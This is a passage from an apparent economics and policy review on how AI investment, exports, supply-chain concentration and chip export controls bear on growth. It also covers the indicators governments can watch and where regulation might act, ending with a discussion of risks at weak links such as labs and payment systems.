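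Carpinelli and colleagues expect sales of AI services to become as important for GDP as AI investment has been. They estimate that a large rack of AI processors costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, so it pays for itself in about a year if customers use it constantly. They assume final users buy most of the output, but no data exist on the split between final users and firms.

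The build-out has not led to a wider investment boom. Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. After adjusting for costs, spending on factory construction fell by 22 per cent in a year, and spending on offices and warehouses by 13 per cent each. Higher interest rates and competition for electricians could explain part of this, as could other causes such as the end of an earlier wave of factory building.

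Rising share prices have probably helped shops and restaurants more than AI's productivity gains have. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites a Bank of France estimate that Americans spend 2.7 cents more for each extra dollar of wealth in shares, which would explain about half of the growth in consumer spending in 2025. At that rate, a $3 trillion fall in share prices would cut spending by $81 billion, or about 0.25% of GDP. Optimism about AI can therefore raise sales at businesses that may never use it, but the effect reverses when investors become less optimistic. Furman estimates that losing both the AI build-out and the gains in AI shares would take about half a percentage point off growth in the following year.

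### What the spending implies about expected gains

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle made $155 billion of capital investments in 2022, and Wachter and Wachter (2026) expect them to invest a total of $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. Companies would not spend this much unless they expected a return, so *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* works backwards from the spending to the productivity gain that would justify it.

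They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so $155 billion a year would maintain a stock of $620 billion. In their model, the stock that firms want grows in proportion to the productivity of the AI sector. If productivity rises by a factor m, the companies have to enlarge the stock from $620 billion to m times that amount and replace what wears out, first on the old stock and then for three years on the new one. In billions of dollars,

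2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m)

which gives an m of about 2.7. The AI sector was around 3 per cent of the economy before the boom, so a 2.7-fold rise adds about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. Two more jumps of the same size by then would add 58 points. Wachter and Wachter give each jump a 50 per cent chance, a value they chose to represent the greatest possible uncertainty.

Even the lowest of these results is far above Acemoglu's estimate of 0.7 per cent in ten years, but they all measure what managers believe. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the managers could be caught up in a bubble, as the builders of fibre-optic networks were in the late 1990s. Companies competing for the same customers could also build too much in total. To address this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company alone and find implied gains from 2-fold at Amazon to 6.1-fold at Oracle.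 The result therefore does not depend on one or two companies, but all five could still be counting on the same customers.

The model adds the output of the AI sector to that of everything else, so no weak link elsewhere can limit the gains from AI. If AI services complement other work, a 2.7-fold rise in what the sector can produce will add less than 5 per cent to GDP. With higher memory prices, the companies also get less computing for their money than the model assumes. And companies would invest just as much if customers were willing to pay far more for the same AI services, so the spending could reflect stronger demand rather than higher productivity.

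### Exports, prices and demand

Trade figures show that the AI build-out quickly reached other countries. Aldasoro and colleagues find that exports of goods with a high AI content, such as chips and servers, have grown faster than any others, but much of the growth came from higher prices. American export prices for these goods rose sharply over two years, while prices of other goods fell or barely changed. If the value of a country's chip exports rises by 50 per cent and their price by 40 per cent, the country has shipped only about 7 per cent more chips.

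Higher prices still make the exporting country richer, because it can buy more imports with each chip it sells. For this reason, incomes in Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore have grown more than real GDP, which measures the volume of production. But the gains stay with a few firms. Five companies earned 43 per cent of Korea's export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27 per cent two years earlier. Countries that import data-centre equipment have paid more for it.

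Prices can help distinguish demand from productivity. Extra demand raises both the price of a product and the amount sold, whereas higher productivity lowers the price. Rising hardware prices therefore point to demand, while the falling prices and growing use of AI services point to productivity gains among the companies that supply them. In most other industries the two effects may overlap. If AI lowers an insurer's costs while households with rising share prices buy more insurance, the insurer's prices might not change, and its output per hour would rise partly because busy staff have less idle time. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that a central bank that mistook strong demand for higher productivity could keep interest rates too low.

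## Where to monitor and where to regulate

Official productivity figures may not show that AI has sped up growth until years later. Researchers at Stanford University and the Federal Reserve have therefore compiled sets of indicators that governments can follow in the meantime.

### Stanford's twelve indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* (2026) follows 12 American statistics that should move if AI sets off explosive growth. The lab started from six signs of an approaching "economic singularity" that the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2021. It kept three of them: faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to capital, and a rising share of information technology in the capital stock. It left out the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could rise if firms added machines before automation raised output much, then fall once machines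 did most of the work and each produced more.

| Indicator | Grade on 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Growth of output | Neutral |
| Growth of TFP | Neutral |
| Growth of output per hour | Neutral |
| Ten-year interest rate after inflation | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any sector | Neutral |
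| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong |
| Growth of energy use | Neutral |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild |

The lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation in these results. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the wider project that includes the tracker, reaches the same conclusion.

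To grade an indicator, the researchers fit a straight-line trend to its values up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measure how far the values tend to stray from it. They then simulate many paths in which the trend stops in 2010 and the indicator only fluctuates around its 2010 level, and compare the indicator's average over the latest year with the simulated values. An average at or above the 80th percentile counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one at or above the 95th as strong evidence. An average at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against transformation.

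This method gives high grades to long trends as well as sudden changes. A share that has risen by 0.3 percentage points every year is now 4.8 points above its 2010 level. If it rarely strays more than 2 points from its trend, the lab will grade it as strong evidence, even though it is rising no faster than it did before ChatGPT. The lab chose this because it regards a continuing trend as evidence. But both of the strong grades went to indicators that have simply kept rising, so we can learn little from them about what AI has done since 2022.

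Some grades will also be due to chance. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators moved independently, about two of the twelve would count as mild or strong evidence. Six counted as such in July, up from five in May. Two of the mild grades, for information equipment and electricity generation, probably partly reflect the data-centre build-out, which can grow even if the companies that use AI gain nothing.

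### Following a dollar through the supply chain

The network-adjusted capital share is the part of each dollar spent on a good that ends up with the owners of capital anywhere in its supply chain. It equals

own capital share + sum over inputs of (input's share of sales × input's network-adjusted capital share)

Suppose that for each dollar of sales, a server maker pays 20 cents to its workers, keeps 20 cents for its owners and spends 60 cents on chips. The chip maker pays 15 cents of each dollar to workers, keeps 55 cents for its owners and spends 30 cents on materials. The materials supplier splits its revenue equally between workers and owners. The owners' network-adjusted share is then 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.50, or 70 per cent, for chips and 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.70, or 62 per cent, for servers. Based on the server maker's own accounts alone, the share would be only 20 per cent. When firms buy from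 one another in a loop, the calculation uses the Leontief inverse.

If the server maker replaced all its workers with robots and nothing else changed, the share for servers would rise to 82 per cent. The other 18 cents of each dollar would still go to workers at the chip maker and the materials supplier. The share would reach 100 per cent only if nobody worked anywhere in the supply chain, including at the firms that make the robots. The industry could then expand without hiring anyone, which is what Binder's calculations assume for the whole economy.

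The measure can also rise without automation because capital's share includes profits. If a shortage doubles the price of chips while the chip maker's costs stay the same, its workers receive 7.5 cents of each dollar of sales and its suppliers 15 cents. The network-adjusted share for chips then rises from 70 to 85 per cent. The memory shortage could have this effect, so a rise in the measure would be stronger evidence of automation if prices were stable.

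The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that the share for electronics has so far been flat or falling slightly, and that the highest share in any sector is below its peak from earlier this century. The lab could usefully publish the same figure for machinery, metals and construction, which together make up half of Binder's fastest-growing mix of industries, compared with about 6 per cent for electronics.

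### The Federal Reserve's sequence

In their July 2026 framework, Soto and colleagues arrange public data in the order in which they expect a general-purpose technology to affect the economy.

The first group of indicators covers what AI can do and what it costs. It includes processor costs, the export prices of Korean memory chips, and METR's estimates of the longest software task an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The second group covers investment and adoption. It includes the accounts of large technology companies, Census figures on data-centre construction and business AI use, and the Fed's index of American chip production. The third group covers productivity by sector, unemployment by age, layoffs, and job openings.

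Soto and colleagues acknowledge flaws in these series. The technology companies' capital spending includes much that is unrelated to AI. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of the property and equipment on Amazon's books, since the company also owns warehouses. The capital spending figures also miss some AI spending, because companies increasingly lease data centres instead of building them. Soto and colleagues publish no series for the price of AI services, because large customers negotiate private contracts and a better model may need fewer words to do the same job.

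Comparing data series can reveal more than any one of them does. For example, if companies kept raising their capital spending while construction of new data centres levelled off, they might be running into shortages or spending more on software. Soto and colleagues divide sectors into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect, and would treat a widening productivity gap between the most and least exposed groups as possible early evidence of AI's effects. The three groups' productivity trends have not changed much so far, and Soto and colleagues conclude that the economy is still in a build-out phase.

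That comparison is better for detecting AI's first effects than for tracking their spread. If AI raised productivity as much in construction and transport as in finance, the gap between them would not widen. Research on bottlenecks also implies that the whole economy gains most when lagging sectors catch up, so faster growth in the least exposed group is worth tracking separately.

### Signals to add

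Neither set of indicators covers AI's share of the work in software and chip research, which would probably be the earliest sign of a feedback loop. In Davidson and colleagues' model, automating 17 per cent of both kinds of research would be enough for explosive growth. That threshold is a share of research costs, but AI companies usually publish the share of tasks or code. The National Science Foundation already surveys American companies about their research spending and could ask for the share by cost. Chip companies' answers would matter most, and these companies have published much less than AI developers.

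Orders and waiting times for machinery and power equipment would show whether the physical economy has begun to expand. The Census Bureau publishes manufacturers' new and unfilled orders every month. A transformer maker with $12 billion of unfilled orders that ships $500 million a month has a two-year backlog. If orders and backlogs rise together, demand is outrunning capacity, as it has for gas turbines. If orders and shipments rise while the backlog stays the same, the industry is growing, which would be the more important sign of industrial acceleration. Duplicate orders can inflate both orders and backlogs. Manufacturers and grid operators have the best data on waiting times.

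Prices of scarce inputs move quickly, and some are public, including Korean export prices and PJM's auction results. Carollo and colleagues find that price rises for data-centre inputs and software have been large enough to raise overall American inflation. Prices are a poor warning of shortages, however, when an input is cheap but essential. A chip maker could pay many times more for a rare metal without much effect on its costs, and then have to stop production when the metal ran out. For such inputs, governments need to know how many suppliers there are and how many months of stock their customers hold.

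Payroll records may give the earliest warning of AI's effect on jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses ADP payroll data from 25,000 American firms. Since November 2022, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8 per cent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2 per cent a year in the least exposed. Researchers disagree about the cause. A Danish study found the same pattern by age, but it was no stronger in firms that encouraged their staff to use AI. These workers are also only about 7 per cent of employment in the sample.

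In slow sectors such as care, construction and education, it would also be useful to track the share of work that people do with AI or hand over to machines. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, the gap between current and expected use was relatively large for robots and self-driving vehicles, so a regular count of the robots in use in these sectors would help.

| Signal | Likely timing | Who holds the data |
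|---|---|---|
| AI's share of software and chip research costs | Earliest | AI developers and chip companies |
| Prices of memory, grid capacity and other scarce inputs | Early | Bank of Korea, grid operators, market research firms |
| Orders and waiting times for machinery and power equipment | Early | Census Bureau, manufacturers, grid operators |
| Jobs for young workers in exposed occupations | Early | Payroll companies |
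| Share of work done with AI or robots in slow sectors | Middle | Census Bureau and private surveys, in part |
| Productivity by sector | Late | Bureau of Labor Statistics, Bureau of Economic Analysis |
| Network-adjusted capital shares | Late | Bureau of Economic Analysis |

Private companies hold much of the data that would show an acceleration early, while government agencies hold most of the data that would show it later. A government that wanted early warning would therefore have to buy data from companies, negotiate for it or require them to report it.

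### Acting where there are few suppliers

A rule is easiest to enforce when only a few firms have to follow it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares how concentrated each step of the AI supply chain is, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the suppliers' squared percentage shares. Four equal suppliers give 2,500 and a single supplier gives 10,000. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

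| Step | Index | Shares measured by |
|---|---|---|
| AI models, by use | about 1,150 | Company |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | Company |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | Company |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | Company |
| Gallium production | 9,804 | Country |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | about 10,000 | Company |

Akimitsu concludes that regulators have focused on the models, where competition is strongest, while the chokepoints lie upstream. Part of the contrast comes from measuring minerals by country and most other steps by company. Measured by country, the concentration index for developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) is about 5,500, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. But packaging and lithography are highly concentrated even when measured by company, so the pattern holds within the chip industry.

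American competition law can do little about a Dutch monopoly in lithography or Chinese control of gallium. Akimitsu therefore expects governments to rely on export controls and on subsidies for new suppliers.

The choice between taxing and licensing an input depends on its share of the buyer's costs. If gallium made up 0.1 per cent of the cost of a chip, a tenfold rise in its price would add only 0.9 per cent, so a tax would barely affect the buyer, while a refusal to sell could stop production. Processors, however, account for roughly three-quarters of a data centre's yearly cost, the National Center for Energy Analytics estimates. A 10 per cent tax on them would raise that cost by nearly 8 per cent, so a government could slow the build-out with a tax as well as a ban.

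*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, makes the case for using chips to govern AI more broadly. As Akimitsu summarises it, computing power suits regulation because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is extremely concentrated. A cluster of thousands of processors is hard to hide because it needs a large building and a lot of electricity. A government can count chips, and it can keep them from a buyer much more easily than it can an algorithm or a data file. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could use computing power to learn who is building the most capable systems, direct resources towards useful projects, and enforce limits. They also warn that badly designed rules could invade privacy and concentrate power.

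A fixed limit on computing power also weakens with time. If the efficiency of AI software keeps tripling each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about a ninth as many in two years. The largest developers would probably use the savings to train better models, so they would still exceed the limit. But by then many smaller developers could train models as capable as those the limit was meant to cover, without exceeding it.

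### What controls have done so far

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI processors and the equipment for making them. Nvidia, which designs most AI processors, responded with the H800, a modified chip that met the rules by exchanging data with other chips more slowly. The department tightened the limits in October 2023. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek nevertheless reported that it had trained a leading model on about 2,000 H800s. In December 2025 President Trump said the United States would let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

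Chinese developers kept releasing models under the chip controls. Akimitsu uses data from the research group Epoch AI, which lists 79 frontier models from Chinese organisations in 2025 and 68 from American ones. In July 2026 Chinese models also accounted for about 66 per cent of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market, since fewer than 6 per cent of American businesses in Ramp's payment data use platforms associated with open models. The model counts also don't show how good the best models are, or how many more China would have built with unlimited chips. The controls probably made computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, but did not stop them from building frontier models.

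China has used its own chokepoint too, requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium from 2023 and banning their export to the United States in 2024. The price of gallium outside China rose sharply, and companies have since announced projects to recover it in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States. None of these projects needs a new mine, because gallium is a by-product of refining alumina. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it.

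Akimitsu finds the same pattern in other minerals. For graphite, the index is about 1,800 for reserves in the ground, 6,100 for mining and 8,600 for processing. This concentration comes from decisions about where to build refineries, so other countries can reduce it by building their own. But that takes years, and a dominant producer can cut its price until the newcomer fails. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. A government could protect a new refinery by guaranteeing to buy its output or by setting a minimum price.

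### Which upstream industries repay support

Ernest Liu studied a more general version of this problem in *Industrial Policies in Production Networks* (2019). Firms often buy too few inputs because credit is expensive or contracts are hard to enforce. Liu showed that these shortfalls add up along a supply chain, so the industries furthest upstream are furthest below their efficient size.

Suppose every firm loses 10 cents in fees and interest for each dollar of inputs it buys. A machine maker that sets aside half of its revenue for parts then gets 45.5 cents of parts for each dollar of sales instead of 50. If the parts maker also sets aside half of its revenue for materials, its supplier receives 20.7 cents instead of 25. Parts production is 9 per cent too small and materials production 17 per cent too small. In Liu's model, a dollar of support does the most good in the industry with the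 largest shortfall, so a dollar spent on materials is worth 10 per cent more than a dollar spent on parts.

Liu found that this measure predicts which sectors South Korea favoured in the 1970s and which China has favoured more recently. Later studies cited by Akimitsu found that the industries South Korea supported kept their gains for decades after the subsidies ended.

Liu's argument gives only limited support for subsidising chips, because it applies to industries whose customers struggle to buy enough, whereas cloud companies have been outbidding everyone else for memory. Makers of transformers or basic metals may be better candidates, especially if many of their customers are small firms that find it hard to borrow. The benefit of a subsidy also goes largely to the industry's customers, so a country that exports most of its chips would subsidise foreign buyers. Liu and Ma's work on innovation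 networks supports subsidising chip research, but on the different ground that other fields learn from it.

### Costs, substitutes and slow adopters

Restricting a bottleneck can harm firms unrelated to the restriction's purpose. When natural disasters hit their suppliers, American firms lost about 20 times as much in sales as one would expect from those suppliers' share of their costs, and a sudden export ban would cut off customers in much the same way. AI chips share factories, memory and packaging with other chips, so controls on one part of the industry can affect the rest. Controls also reduce sales for firms in the country that imposes them.

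Substitutes then reduce the benefit, much faster for some inputs than for others. Cobalt-free batteries grew from about 10 per cent of the electric vehicle market in 2020 to over 55 per cent in 2025, but magnets without rare earths are only about a tenth as strong as the best magnets with them. When a material is expensive, firms usually respond first by using less of it. The US Department of Energy estimates that doubling the price of heavy rare earths would cut the amount used in certain magnets by about 43 per cent, which implies an elasticity of about 0.8. Lithography machines are closer to the magnets than to the batteries in how hard they are to replace, so controls on them should work for longer than controls on most inputs. The controls also give China a strong reason to develop its own machines.

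Another objection is that governments may gain more by helping AI spread than by controlling one sector. In Ding's history of earlier technologies, countries that trained many competent engineers did better than those that led a single new industry. Rules in the slow sectors could therefore matter as much as chip policy. Medical regulators decide which hospital tasks a machine may do, building codes determine which construction methods are legal, and utility regulators decide who pays for new power lines. If these rules stay as they are, the sectors they govern may remain weak links however cheap AI becomes. But easing them could remove protections that patients and tenants need, so governments have to judge each rule by what it prevents.

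Recent American state laws apply to large developers whatever sector their models are used in, so they follow neither approach. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both place their main duties on frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's law identifies the models by the computing used to train them, as the work on computing power suggests doing.

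A law of this kind covers a model whether a bank or a builder uses it, so legislators do not have to guess which sectors AI will change. It does not cover much of what happens downstream, where a hospital or a small software firm may combine a model with other tools in a dangerous way. It also gives governments little information about chip research or automated factories, although it could require developers to report how much of their own research AI does.

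### Economic reach and danger

State legislators chose to regulate developers because of the harm their models might do, and that harm has little to do with how much the models add to GDP. Jones argues that weak links delay AI's benefits but may also make its risks arrive sooner. An economy gains a great deal only after nearly all the essential tasks are automated, but someone who wants to cause harm may need to disrupt only one. Jones gives the example of a person who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

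In a weak-link production function, improving one task raises output much less than disrupting it lowers output. If a product needs 20 equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, making one task ten times as productive while the other 19 stay fixed raises output by less than 5 per cent. Cutting that task to a tenth of its normal level lowers output by 31 per cent, and stopping it altogether stops production.

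A ranking of sectors by Domar weight would therefore be a poor guide to where AI is dangerous. Virology laboratories are a negligible part of the economy, yet an accident or attack at one could kill people in every country. Clearing systems, which settle payments between banks, earn little compared with the trade that depends on them. Electricity is important to the economy, and losing it is dangerous. Construction has one of the largest effects on long-run growth, but a mistake on one building site does little damage elsewhere. GDP also leaves out some of AI's benefits. Conversable Economist suggests that better health from AI-based research could matter more to people than faster growth.

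Jones's argument is weaker where a damaged link is easy to replace. If hackers shut down one bank, its customers can use another, and engineers can often restore a failed computer system within days. AI can also help defenders find flaws before attackers do. The risk is greatest where there is only one supplier, the damage spreads faster than people can respond, or nobody can undo it, as with a new disease.

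Stanford's tracker could go years without showing decisive evidence after an AI model had become capable of serious sabotage, because its indicators measure growth. Governments therefore need separate tests of what models can do, and they need to run them before the models are released.

Where possible, protecting the vulnerable links may be better than limiting AI. A limit on chips would slow cancer researchers as well as criminals, whereas requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders would burden few others. Banks and power companies could keep backup systems that don't share software with their main ones. Regulators of laboratories, banks and power grids would be responsible for these measures, even though those sectors don't make AI.
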